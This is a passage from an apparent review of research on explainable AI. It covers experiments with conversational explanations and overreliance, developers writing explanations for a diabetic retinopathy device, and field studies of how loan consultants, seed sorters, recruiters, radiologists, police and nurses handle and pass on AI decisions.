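| Messages each participant sent | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences in each of the model's replies | 17.8 | 12.0 |
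| Participants' rating of the model as co-constructive (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Participants' rating of their own understanding, before and after (1 to 5) | 2.4, then 3.7 | 2.5, then 3.8 |
| Statements judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Application questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the longer instructions, the model tested participants' prior knowledge more often and participants did more of the explaining themselves, as intended. They noticed the difference and rated the model accordingly, but didn't understand the topic significantly better.

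The model seems to have been better at asking whether people understood than at responding when they didn't. The researchers found 14 exchanges in which someone signalled confusion, and checked whether the model's next explanation was easier to read. One measure of text complexity fell by about 10 per cent for sleep and 9 per cent for black holes, but more than doubled for Quarto. The Quarto figure comes from only two exchanges, and the results varied widely on every topic.

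Fichtel and colleagues suspect that the model was at fault, not the theory, because earlier research on tutoring had found that adapting to the learner helps. They may be right, since newer models may do better and a typed chat hides frowns and hesitation. But this reply has the same weakness as Buijsman's defence of explanations, because any failure could be blamed on insufficiently good co-construction. Participants who explained more themselves did score slightly higher, which gives the theory some support. However, the correlation was weak, and people who already understood the topic may have found it easier to explain.

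Both groups felt they understood much more after the chat. It is unclear how much they learned, because the researchers tested their knowledge only afterwards, and someone guessing would get about half of the 14 statements right. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with language models, likewise concludes that these models can increase confidence without reliably improving knowledge.

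In *Editable XAI* (2026), some people struggled to make sense of an AI system's rules when they could only read them, and reported understanding them better when they could edit them. One participant said they knew the rule well because they had created it. That is believable, but Nadia couldn't learn a bank's lending rules this way, because the bank won't let her rewrite them.

### Correcting a misreading

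The best evidence for dialogue comes from Xuan and colleagues. In their interviews, people filled the gaps in an explanation with guesses, and offering more explanations didn't reliably correct those guesses, whether on a dashboard or through a chatbot that answered questions. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that compares each question with a written account of what the displayed explanation can and cannot show. If Nadia looked at her attribution and asked what she should change to get the loan, the chatbot would explain why an attribution can't show that and then give her a counterfactual that does.

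An experiment tested the chatbot on 316 people. Some saw a SHAP attribution for an application to raise a credit card limit. Others saw a curve showing how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same. Within each group, some people saw the explanation alone, some used a restricted chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

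| Share of those six questions answered correctly | Attribution | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, rising from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent for attributions, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" indiscriminately. An effect of practice is harder to rule out, because chatbot users spent about six minutes longer on the study and no group spent that time with an ordinary chatbot. However, users of the full version clearly outperformed users of the restricted one, who took almost as long.

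This is a successful case of monitoring, because the chatbot used people's questions to detect what they had misunderstood. It also answers part of the faithfulness objection. The researchers had written down what each kind of explanation could support, and separate programs calculated the figures, so the language model's statements could be checked against both. The experiment didn't test whether people who read explanations correctly also make better decisions.

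### Conversation and overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured the decisions of 306 people, who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two chatbots with set questions, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted any question.

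Oversight depends on people keeping a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Without explanations, people who were right at first did so 57 per cent of the time on average. This fell to 29 per cent with the dashboard, 23 and 26 per cent with the simpler chatbots, and 11 per cent with the GPT-4 chatbot. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were also the worst at identifying which inputs had most influenced the AI. The paper's statistical test showed no significant difference between the simpler chatbots and the dashboard, although its abstract says that conversation improved understanding.

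Each participant saw only a few wrong recommendations, and He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. Even so, the drop from 57 to 11 per cent is large. They suggest that fluent answers made the explanations seem more plausible and gave people an illusion of understanding. Their chatbots answered questions about the recommendation, whereas Xuan and colleagues' chatbot also told people when they were asking too much of an explanation. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch errors should be wary of a chatbot that only elaborates on the model's advice.

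### Developers writing for nurses and patients

Most people who receive an explanation get it from a letter, a screen or a leaflet rather than a conversation, and a software developer may have written it. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied how well developers write explanations, using the coursework of 194 graduate students in software engineering and machine learning. Most of the students had relevant experience. Counting internships and research, 63 per cent had experience in data science and 51 per cent in software engineering, and 29 per cent had worked in industry.

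The students received a model for an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device uses a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 to 4. Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student had to write two explanations, one of the device in general and one of a single result, which the researchers expected to take about eight hours in total. The course had covered explanation methods and briefly warned that different readers have different needs, but it hadn't covered the disease or how clinicians talk to patients.

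In the first experiment, 124 students also received a policy to follow. The short version was one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The long version added a list of requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, the personal data it used and how to report harm. Each version came with one of two purposes (effective collaboration between people and AI, or the dignity of individuals) or with none, which made six groups. The students chose their own audience and assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades.

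A semester later, 70 other students formed the seventh group. They all received the long list and instructions that named nurses and patients as the audience, and their grades depended on compliance.

In the first experiment, neither the length of the policy nor its purpose made much difference. Students mostly wrote about what they already understood. They tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not the policy asked for it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although even the short version required this. Many claimed to have complied when they plainly hadn't, which suggests a risk in any rule that relies on companies to assess themselves.

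Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but only 20 per cent of graded students disclosed the personal data used to produce a result, and 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm. Nahar and colleagues coded four kinds of failure across both experiments to see why explanations remained poor.

| Failure | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert couldn't interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of explanations of a result, 12% of general ones | A list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the picture |
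| Readers would need to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations | A picture with highlighted areas and no account of what they mean |
| Patients would need medical knowledge | 22% of explanations for patients | The word "neovascularization" with no definition |
| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations | Accuracy figures for different groups, with no advice about which patients need extra care |

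Stricter grading significantly reduced only the last of these failures, mainly in the explanations for nurses. Having to describe harms and how to report them made students think about more than the model, even if they were only trying to satisfy the grader.

A few students did much better. One student's summary told the patient that the scan showed proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can cause blindness. It ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." The summary explains the diagnosis and what the patient should do about it, but not how the model reached its result. According to Nahar and colleagues, even the good explanations contained far more than the clinicians they had spoken to wanted. These clinicians would have left out the highlighted pictures that nearly every student included.

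An experiment with human explainers somewhat supports the idea that people need to hear what a thing is for as well as how it works. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained explainers taught the board game Quarto to 104 people. Some heard mainly about the pieces and rules, some about strategy and what makes the game interesting, and some about how the two connect. People in the last group were slightly better at applying what they had learned, but no better at recalling facts. However, explaining a board game is very different from explaining a diagnosis.

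The students did worst on the requirement to write at the reading level of an American eighth-grader, who is about 13. Only four explanations of a result passed, and no student passed on both tasks. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The good summary for the patient has 41 words in three sentences and about 1.8 syllables per word, so it scores about 11 and fails. Its author could have lowered the score by leaving out the name of the disease, which the patient will need when she calls a specialist. The formula is easy to apply, but a regulator who relied on it would penalise one of the best answers in the study.

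### How far the developer study reaches

The researchers judged these explanations themselves, after interviewing patients, clinicians and regulators about screening devices, and no nurse or patient read them. Two raters coded 40 of the explanations for the four kinds of failure and agreed closely. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but not that the explanations would have confused patients. The researchers acknowledge that their expertise may have made them harsher than ordinary readers.

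Students also lack support that professionals often have. A company selling a medical device usually has staff or consultants who know the regulations, and its developers can ask clinicians what they need. The study therefore provides little evidence about explanations in approved devices. It is more informative about ordinary software, where a developer may have a page of principles and nobody to ask.

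The effect of enforcement is also less certain than it looks, because the graded students took the course in a different semester and knew who their readers were. Nahar and colleagues note that compliance didn't rise for the requirement to name the responsible organisation, the only one they had dropped from the second experiment. This suggests that grading caused the other increases, but it doesn't separate the effect of grading from the effect of knowing who the readers were.

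The more important gap for the social-process view is that no group could interview patients or try out a draft on them. The experiment shows that developers who work without their readers write poor explanations, as the view predicts, but it can't show that meeting the readers would have helped.

### Rules that demand meaningful explanations

The GDPR requires "meaningful information", and other laws require plain language. Someone has to work out what that means for a particular reader, and most of these students couldn't, even when their grades depended on it. Enforcement worked better for requirements that a marker could check on the page, such as stating the device's limitations. Rules should therefore list the facts an explanation must contain, including whom to contact about an error, and require some other way of checking whether people understand it.

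The obvious method is to test the explanation on people like its intended readers. Nadia's bank could give its refusal letter to 20 past applicants and ask them what the decision was based on, what they could do next, and which of several questions the letter doesn't answer. The last question matters because participants in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues often read an explanation correctly and still drew conclusions it didn't support. A regulator would need to set the questions and decide who takes part; otherwise the bank could choose easy questions and well-informed readers.

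Nahar and colleagues also recommend giving developers more specific guidance and training like that of medical students, who practise on actors playing patients. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the study didn't test either.

Testing on readers would add to the cost, which a small company may find hard to justify if its system makes minor decisions. Testing also wouldn't reveal that the missed payments on Nadia's file belong to another customer, so the letter would still have to identify who can check the record.

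## Field studies of explanation inside organisations

Most people in these experiments stood to lose little more than a small bonus or a grade if an explanation was bad. At work, a bad explanation can lose a company a customer or damage an employee's standing with the people she advises. Researchers who spend months in a workplace can watch what people do under that pressure. They can see a routine change from one year to the next, compare what staff tell a customer with what they admit afterwards, and notice when everyone opens a result but no one acts on it. But they have no randomised comparison group and usually only a few sites, so they are better at describing how a practice arose than at proving what caused it.

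In *Please Explain* (2022), the organisation researchers Ella Hafermalz and Marleen Huysman proposed three questions for this kind of research: who uses an explanation, what purpose it serves, and where it resides. The answers seem obvious for a SHAP chart, which a program shows to a user to help them understand the model. They are much less obvious when an employee has to pass on an AI system's decision to somebody else.

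### Three workplaces where AI took over the decision

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three workplaces where managers had given a decision to an AI tool. The experts who used to make the decision couldn't easily overrule the tool, but still had to explain the result to the clients they advised. The three researchers had been doing separate field studies and noticed this shared problem when they discussed their work.

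| | Bank | Plant breeder | Recruitment department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | German bank, about 135,000 employees | Biotechnology company, about 3,000 employees | Consumer goods company, over 200,000 employees |
| Who explained to whom | Loan consultants to customers | Seed sorters to supply chain managers | Recruiters to senior managers |
| What the tool decided | Whether to lend, and on what terms | Which seeds to keep | Which candidates to interview |
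| Fieldwork | January 2019 to January 2025 | March 2021 to April 2023 | October 2018 to April 2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| Interviews and informal conversations | 55 with consultants, 15 with customers | 15 with sorters, 8 with managers | 35 with recruiters, 21 with managers |

The interview counts come from the paper's overview of its data. For recruitment they add up to 56, although the text gives 46.

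The researchers wanted to know how experts keep their authority when they no longer decide anything. By authority they mean that clients accept and follow what an expert tells them. They found four ways of explaining an AI decision:

- Masking is hiding the tool's output and explaining the decision from one's own expertise.
- Showcasing is displaying the output and keeping one's own judgement out of it.
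- Enhancing is adding new knowledge to the output so that the client can use it.
- Calibrating is adjusting how the tool presents its output so that it convinces the client without any visible judgement by the expert.

According to Mayer and colleagues, experts started by masking when their clients respected their knowledge and by showcasing when their clients doubted it. Whether they later changed their approach depended on how much contact they had with those clients.

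### The loan consultants

Until 2017, the bank's consultants had considerable freedom. They couldn't lend to unemployed people, but they could approve a borderline applicant at a higher interest rate. When they refused someone, they usually pointed to something concrete, such as existing debts, and said another loan would make things worse.

Then the bank began using a machine learning tool to make the decision. A consultant entered the customer's data, and the tool approved or refused the loan. With each refusal, it produced a page of bullet points giving the reasons. Managers meant this page to help consultants understand and explain the decision, but consultants often found it baffling. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whose page gave "unstable financial situation" as the reason for refusal.

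The consultants avoided showing customers the page and gave reasons of their own. If the page gave low income as the reason but the consultant could see that the income was high, he might say that the bank had raised its threshold or that the customer had a bad credit history. One consultant found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency markets, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

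The consultants did this because they were afraid of looking unnecessary. A customer who realised that the consultant only typed in the data might as well apply online. One consultant told the researchers that by admitting how much he depended on the tool, he was in effect arguing himself out of a job.

In one observed meeting, a consultant looked at his screen and told a customer that the bank had refused him because of a problem in his credit history. The customer was surprised, since he had no outstanding debts, but he gave up when the consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer didn't know about. The paper doesn't report what reason the tool displayed, so the consultant may have been repeating it, but the customer couldn't have known whether he was. He might have spent weeks trying to correct an entry that the consultant had made up, and if the real reason was an error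 elsewhere in his data, he had lost his chance to find it.

This failure is more basic than any in the experiments. The page only approximated the tool's reasoning, so customers who saw it might still not have learned the truth. But they would have had a statement from the bank that they could dispute, and European law gives people a right to a truthful account of how an automated system used their data. Better explanation software wouldn't have helped while the person holding the explanation had a reason to hide it.

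Mayer and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a lack of learning. Most customers apply for a loan once or a few times over several years, and few felt able to argue with an expert. Some who doubted what they had heard planned to try another bank. The consultants therefore got little criticism and carried on as before. By the researchers' last visit in 2025, a manager worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches and personal advisers.

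That account is plausible but incomplete. The customer who said he had no debts was giving the consultant feedback, and the consultant talked over him. Perhaps the consultant learned nothing because ignoring the feedback had no consequences for him. The researchers also spent fewer days observing the bank than either of the other two workplaces. The tool had been in use there for over a year when they arrived, so their description of the earlier period relies on people's memories.

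### The seed sorters

Seed sorters at the plant breeder used to judge seeds by rubbing them between their palms and looking for defects. They also chose among 150 sorting parameters, such as colour and shape. Supply chain managers relied on what the sorters told them about each batch's quality when deciding which buyer should get it.

In 2017 the company's board decided to automate seed sorting. The new machines took x-ray, chlorophyll and light images of every seed, and a model separated the good ones from the bad. The machines removed rejected seeds immediately, so nobody could reverse a decision. Sorters loaded the seeds, cleaned the floor, and explained the results to the managers using a report and a graph.

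At first the sorters masked the output much as the loan consultants did. When a manager asked why the machine had rejected so many seeds, a sorter would look for a visible defect and blame the colour or the size, without knowing whether the model had used that feature. One sorter explained that managers wouldn't know what to do if told that the model had decided.

The managers soon found these answers useless, because "colour" didn't help them choose a country for each batch. One complained in a team meeting. Meanwhile the sorters, who watched the machines every day, had begun to notice patterns in the images that seemed to go with slower or less even growth. They started showing these images to managers and explaining what the patterns might mean for a particular climate or buyer. They also asked where a batch was going, so that they knew what to look for. These conversations became weekly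 meetings.

This is the clearest case of co-construction in the field studies. The sorters didn't know beforehand what the managers needed, and the managers couldn't have told them which patterns to look for. Each side's questions changed what the other paid attention to. An experiment with a 15-minute chat couldn't have captured this, because the sorters had to acquire the knowledge before they could use it to explain anything.

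They explained the seed rather than the model. A statement that an uneven chlorophyll level can mean uneven germination may be true even if the model ignored chlorophyll in that batch, so it might be unfaithful as an account of the model. Its advantage is that someone can test it by planting the seeds. The sorters ran small projects that compared image features with results in the field. One sorter had already learned from buyers that batches he would have sorted differently had turned out well.

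The people who gained were mostly inside the company. Managers used the images in negotiations with buyers, and when a buyer complained, they phoned a sorter for evidence that the seed had been good. Sometimes they concluded that the buyer had handled it badly and refused a refund. They may have been right, but the company's own staff interpreted the images, and the buyer had no independent expert to do the same. An explanation that two colleagues build together can still be one-sided for a third person affected by the result.

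### The recruiters

The recruiters had a different problem, because their clients had never had much respect for their expertise. Senior managers believed they knew better than anyone in human resources who would succeed in their teams. They complained that recruiters sent them weak candidates, and the recruiters' appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

From mid-2018, an AI tool screened applicants by comparing their personality traits with patterns it had found among employees. Recruiters now saw a score instead of CVs and motivation letters, and pressed a button to filter out everyone below a threshold. They were open about this and put the scores on their slides, along with a word cloud of each candidate's traits. One recruiter deliberately left out her own judgement to make the result look as objective as possible. Another admitted that she had no idea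 whether the words in the cloud were a candidate's strongest or weakest traits.

The managers were impressed at first but then started asking questions. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, was told it was low, and wanted to know why. Another knew that candidates should score above 1,000 but not what the number meant. In Miller's terms, they wanted contrastive explanations, which the tool didn't provide.

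At the end of 2019, the recruiters and the tool's developers began a four-month project to design a new report. It compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, described every score in words, and suggested interview questions about the weaker traits. Managers liked and used the report. One would tell a candidate that, according to the AI, she was not very open to experience, and ask when she had last left her comfort zone. In another interview, a manager who doubted a candidate's motivation decided to hire her partly because she had the highest score.

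The new report answered the managers' question better than the old one. But the recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions, and then presented the result as the tool's own. A manager who thought the computer had picked the comparison group would be less likely to ask why it was chosen than one who knew a recruiter had picked it. A bank that chooses the baseline for a SHAP chart is making the same kind of choice as the recruiters did with the comparison groups.

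Mayer and colleagues consider this a success for the recruiters' authority, at least in the short run, though they write that the practice let recruiters "lure" managers into accepting the tool's decisions. They didn't examine whether people with high scores did better in the job. The managers couldn't easily find out, because they met only the candidates the tool had let through. If the tool was rejecting good applicants, managers couldn't have learned this from the improved report. The applicants had no part in designing the report.

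Both the recruiters and the seed sorters improved their explanations after repeated contact with their clients. Their clients also had more power than the bank's customers. A senior manager could reject a recruiter's candidate, and a supply chain manager could complain in front of colleagues. In Bovens's terms, these clients were something like a forum, because they could ask questions and penalise bad answers. Three workplaces are too few to separate the effects of frequent contact and client power. If a bank only arranged more meetings between consultants and customers, the consultants might get better at masking.

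### Radiologists who could reject the AI's answer

Experts who still make the decision themselves are more likely to catch an AI system's mistakes. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large teaching hospital in an American city. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work, documented over 1,000 diagnoses, and did 33 interviews.

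Three departments used AI tools that gave results without reasons. In each department, radiologists reached their own conclusions before looking at the AI's. The two conclusions differed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist examined | Several series of CT images, with adjustable contrast and angle | Mammograms from two angles, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
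| What the AI showed | A circle around each suspected nodule | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated the AI's result and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the same x-ray again and kept the original answer |

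Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results. They worked out how each result related to their own judgement, a practice Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation. A radiologist would zoom in on the circled spot, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast, and compare older scans. One specialist found that the AI had circled three spots he hadn't flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another recognised two circled spots as parts of the ribcage that can resemble nodules.

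These specialists checked the AI without any explanation from it. The scans contained enough evidence to test its claim, and a circle showed them where to look. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can verify. It also suggests that, for some tasks, access to the underlying evidence is more useful than an explanation of the model.

The breast specialists also had a mark to follow and images to examine, but they had much less time, and years of false alarms had convinced them that checking was rarely worth it. One described the tool as just another step she had to get through. In the formula for deciding when to check advice, both the time required and the little they expected to learn counted against checking. They ignored the AI, whereas people in the laboratory often relied on it too much, and they might have missed a correct warning as a result.

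Radiologists in the bone age department could do little to examine the AI's results. The AI might return 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook had only one picture for each year. A radiologist who disagreed with the AI could only look at the same x-ray and pictures again. In one case, a radiologist put a child's bone age between 8 and 9, and the AI put it between 9 and 10. She tried to find out why they differed, learned nothing new, and kept her answer.

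An explanation could have let these radiologists check how the tool reached its results. The developers' technical papers described a way of highlighting the parts of the x-ray that had most influenced the result, but the hospital hadn't installed it. One radiologist said that if the tool was looking at the wrist bones, she and her colleagues might disagree with it. A highlighted image would have shown her whether it was. Even so, it might not have helped, since most clinicians in Jabbour's experiment failed to act on highlighted images that exposed a fault.

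A leader of AI research at the hospital thought explanations were unnecessary because people would accept a tool once they saw that it performed well. The bone age tool had performed very well in published tests, agreeing with radiologists more than 95 per cent of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal for their age. The radiologists still didn't trust it because they were troubled by the exact ages it gave. But if the tool's estimate is 9 years 8 months and a doctor's is 8 years, both may fall within the normal range for that child. The differences may have mattered less for treatment than the radiologists thought, and someone could have pointed this out without explaining the model.

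Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't establish which department made the best use of its tool, because they had no full record of what later happened to the patients. In one case, a breast specialist asked a patient to return because of a suspicious area that the AI hadn't marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the area harmless. Taking the AI's result into account might have spared the patient the second visit, though the colleague's judgement could have been wrong. The study is strong evidence that the lung specialists used the AI's results thoughtfully, but it doesn't show that their patients did better.

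### Interpreters between the system and its users

In some organisations, the people assigned to explain an AI system neither built it nor act on its results. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva studied such a group during 31 months with the Dutch police in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). The police had introduced a system that predicted crime, and intelligence officers had to turn its predictions into advice for the rest of the force.

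Mayer and colleagues describe a case in which police officers struggled to make sense of reports on a system's predictions and came to depend on intelligence officers to interpret them. The intelligence officers couldn't see why the system had made a prediction either. They first passed predictions on, then added their own interpretations, and eventually replaced some predictions with their own judgement.

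An experienced intelligence officer may well know more about local crime than an algorithm, so the change could have improved the advice. But a manager who mistakes a colleague's opinion for a prediction can't evaluate either. He may blame the algorithm for something it never predicted, or credit it with the officer's success and buy more of it. The German bank had the same problem, but here the people receiving the explanation worked for the same organisation as the people giving it.

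Nurses did a similar job at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. In 2018 the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that estimates which emergency patients have or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses on a rapid response team monitored the estimates. When a patient was at high risk, they telephoned the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment.

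Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this arrangement in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) and found that the system worked only because the nurses did a lot of unplanned work. A nurse who phones a doctor about a patient she has never seen reverses the usual hierarchy, and the doctor may be busy or annoyed. The nurses had to find ways to present the alert so that doctors would listen, and to connect the risk estimate with the patient's chart. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mends the disruption that a new technology causes in people's routines.

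*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020), which Mark Sendak and the team that built Sepsis Watch wrote with Elish, argues that accountability doesn't depend on an interpretable model alone. It recommends defining the problem carefully in its setting, building relationships with the people involved, respecting professional discretion, and continuing to collect feedback. The nurses' calls fit this advice well, since a doctor could ask questions, object that the patient had another condition, and leave the decision unchanged. But developers have an interest in the view that their model needn't be explainable, and good relationships could also lead doctors to trust a bad model. The hospital would still have to compare the alerts with what happened to patients.

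### Answering to colleagues

The usual picture of one user reading one explanation leaves out the colleagues that user may have to answer to. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue that research on trustworthy AI neglects organisational accountability, the everyday work people do to show colleagues that they are acting properly for their organisation. For example, a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis may have to defend it to other doctors, using what the AI told her.

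Procter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account. A formal account, such as a written procedure or the minutes of a meeting, stays the same whoever reads it. A situated account suits the person asking and the moment, and the speaker can rephrase it if the listener looks lost. Often people need no explicit account because they share enough training to see why a colleague did something, which Procter and colleagues call natural accountability. AI systems can produce formal accounts most easily. It is much harder to build a system that can detect when a colleague needs an explanation and predict what that colleague will find odd.

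The difference helps explain why the seed sorters succeeded. The graph for each batch was a formal account, the same for every manager. At the weekly meeting, the sorters could give situated accounts that depended on where the seed was going. The loan consultants also gave situated accounts, but they tailored them to what a customer would believe, so adapting an explanation can serve dishonest purposes as well as honest ones.

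Procter and colleagues support their argument with three observational studies of breast cancer care, selected from about 20 years of fieldwork in healthcare. The first looked at the British screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second followed meetings where different specialists combined their findings into a treatment plan. The third observed a trial of a computer system that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The team's earlier work on that trial described how readers had to "repair" the machine's marks by using their professional knowledge to work out what the marks could mean.

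In those meetings, a radiologist has to justify her diagnosis with reasons that other specialists can examine from the standpoint of their own specialties. A computed explanation would have to help her do this. A list of influential pixels might help, but reading it out to them wouldn't be enough.

The studies are weaker evidence about present-day AI. Only the third involved a decision-support system, and Procter and colleagues accept that critics might object to the age of the material. They reply that people still need to account for themselves to colleagues as technologies change. They are probably right, but that doesn't settle how people will meet this need once a system can write a fluent justification for them. A doctor might repeat such a justification without doing the interpretive work that the mammogram readers did.

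### Learning between developers and staff

Staff can also gain understanding while developers are still building the system. *Public Organizations in Transition* (van Krimpen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, reports three empirical studies of public organisations. One used action research, in which the researcher takes part in the work being studied, to examine how repeated interaction between developers and other staff during development affects explainability.

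The model became easier to explain because people in the organisation learned more, not because anyone examined its inner workings. This closely fits the view of explanation as a social process. It also means that the benefit depends on those people. If they leave, or if the organisation hires new staff who never met the developers, the model becomes as hard to explain as before unless someone has passed on what they learned.

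van Krimpen's case study of developers and end-users found limits to this learning. On the surface, working together blurred the boundaries between the two groups, but deep differences in language and understanding remained. A new boundary also appeared among the end-users, between those who had taken part and those who hadn't. If Nadia's bank asked three loan officers to help design its model, they might understand it well, and their colleagues would still receive a score on a screen. The three might even become interpreters on whom everyone else depends, as the intelligence officers did.

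Van Krimpen also found that staff spent a lot of time on the process without clear returns and needed new skills. He nevertheless recommends that public organisations experiment with AI, because they can learn what it requires only by using it. That may be good advice for a low-risk system, but when a system makes decisions about the public, the organisation's early mistakes harm other people.

### Time, expertise, feedback and authority

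The three workplaces and the three hospital departments differ in ways that help explain what people did with AI results.

| Case | Time and contact | Recipient's expertise | What could reveal a mistake | Who could overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan customers | Usually one meeting | Little knowledge of lending | Almost nothing the customer could see | Not the consultant |
| Supply chain managers | Weekly meetings | Buyers and logistics | Results in the field, buyers' complaints | Nobody, once the machine had sorted the seed |
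| Senior managers hiring staff | Ten-minute briefings, often with the same recruiters | The job itself | The interview, for candidates who got one | The manager, but only by rejecting a candidate |
| Lung specialists | Busy, but willing to spend extra time | Diagnosis | Detailed scans and older images | The radiologist |
| Breast specialists | Under three minutes for each patient | Diagnosis | Older images and further tests | The radiologist |
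| Bone age specialists | A few cases among many others | Diagnosis | The same x-ray and a textbook | The radiologist |

Authority to overrule the AI was clearly not enough, because radiologists in all three departments had both authority and expertise, but two departments made little use of the AI. The lung specialists also had evidence they could examine further, and they believed the extra minutes were worthwhile. If any of these four conditions is missing, an organisation that has formally put a human in charge may get someone who opens the AI's result and ignores it. Lebovitz and colleagues call this unengaged "augmentation", using quotation marks because the AI isn't really adding to the expert's judgement.

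Expertise also affected what people asked for. The senior managers knew enough about hiring to notice that a score without a comparison was meaningless, while the loan customers couldn't tell a plausible reason from a true one. This is a problem for the idea that explanations should adapt to their audience, because the people who most need an explainer to adapt also find it hardest to tell when the explainer is misleading them.

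The recruiters learned whether managers found their explanations convincing. The seed sorters learned this and also learned how the seed grew, which was the only feedback that could show an explanation was wrong. An organisation that surveys its staff or customers about explanations learns only whether people find them convincing, so its scores could keep rising while its decisions got no better.

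### Acceptable decisions and correctable decisions

Mayer and colleagues judge explanation mainly by whether clients accept a decision and continue to value the expert. Those criteria are reasonable in a study of authority, but for oversight it matters more whether an explanation enabled somebody to change a wrong decision.

By that standard, the loan consultants' explanations achieved nothing, and may have stopped customers from looking for the real error. The recruiters' report helped managers ask better interview questions, so they could still turn down applicants the tool had overrated, but it couldn't bring back applicants the tool had wrongly rejected. The seed sorters couldn't recover seeds the machine had already thrown out, but they helped managers send a batch to a suitable place, and their responsibility for validating the models after complaints gave them at least a way to find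 faults.

The lung specialists could correct the AI's errors or their own before a diagnosis reached the patient's doctor. Sepsis Watch also allowed for correction, because the nurse called a doctor before treatment began. In both hospitals, someone with the authority to decide received the AI's output early enough to act on it.

Mayer and colleagues advise managers to encourage open dialogue and let clients say which explanations they find useful. The seed sorters' experience supports this. But a company could follow this advice and only make its clients more agreeable, so it should also count how many decisions change after someone questions them, and check whether those changes were right. If hundreds of customers dispute their refusals and the bank never reverses one, either the tool is extraordinarily accurate or the conversations have no real influence on the bank's decisions.

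### Selected sites and older systems

These researchers worked where they could get access, and an organisation that lets a stranger watch it for months is probably not typical. Mayer and colleagues also chose their three cases after noticing what they had in common, which is a sensible way to develop a theory but a poor way to test it. Their two conditions, respected expertise and frequent contact, fit all three workplaces partly because the researchers derived them from those workplaces. Studying a fourth workplace, where customers meet the same consultant every month but have no power over him, would test the theory.

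The American teaching hospital had leading specialists and strong professional standards. Lebovitz and colleagues expect that hospitals with fewer resources would find it harder to question AI results properly. If so, one department out of three may be an optimistic figure, though it is not an estimate of how common the practice is.

Most of the systems in these studies date from before 2025 and made narrow predictions, such as a credit decision or the location of a nodule. The tools at the American hospital didn't change during the study, because a clinical AI system couldn't keep learning after regulators had approved it. Staff could get used to how such a tool behaved, as the breast specialists did, but they have less time to learn when to doubt a system that changes every few months.

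Language models could also change who explains to whom. Mayer and colleagues suggest that these models might help experts tailor explanations to clients, or let clients interpret an AI decision without the expert. A customer at the German bank could now ask a chatbot whether the consultant's story about a new income threshold made sense. The chatbot might encourage him to ask for the real reason, but it couldn't supply it.

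van Krimpen's third study asked professionals at public inspectorates, in a workshop and interviews, how they expected generative AI to affect their work. They saw a use for it as a sparring partner that challenges their views, and he concludes that this requires well-developed professional skill. These were expectations, so they can't show whether an inspector who argues with a chatbot would correct its mistakes or be talked into them.

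## Surveys, interviews and compliance checks

The field studies described a few workplaces in detail. Surveys and interviews can reach many more organisations, but they mostly collect what people say about their own work. A loan consultant who invents reasons to give his customers may admit it to a researcher he has known for months, but is less likely to write it on a questionnaire. Compliance checks by outsiders don't depend on such admissions, but outsiders have often been able to check only whether an organisation published a document.

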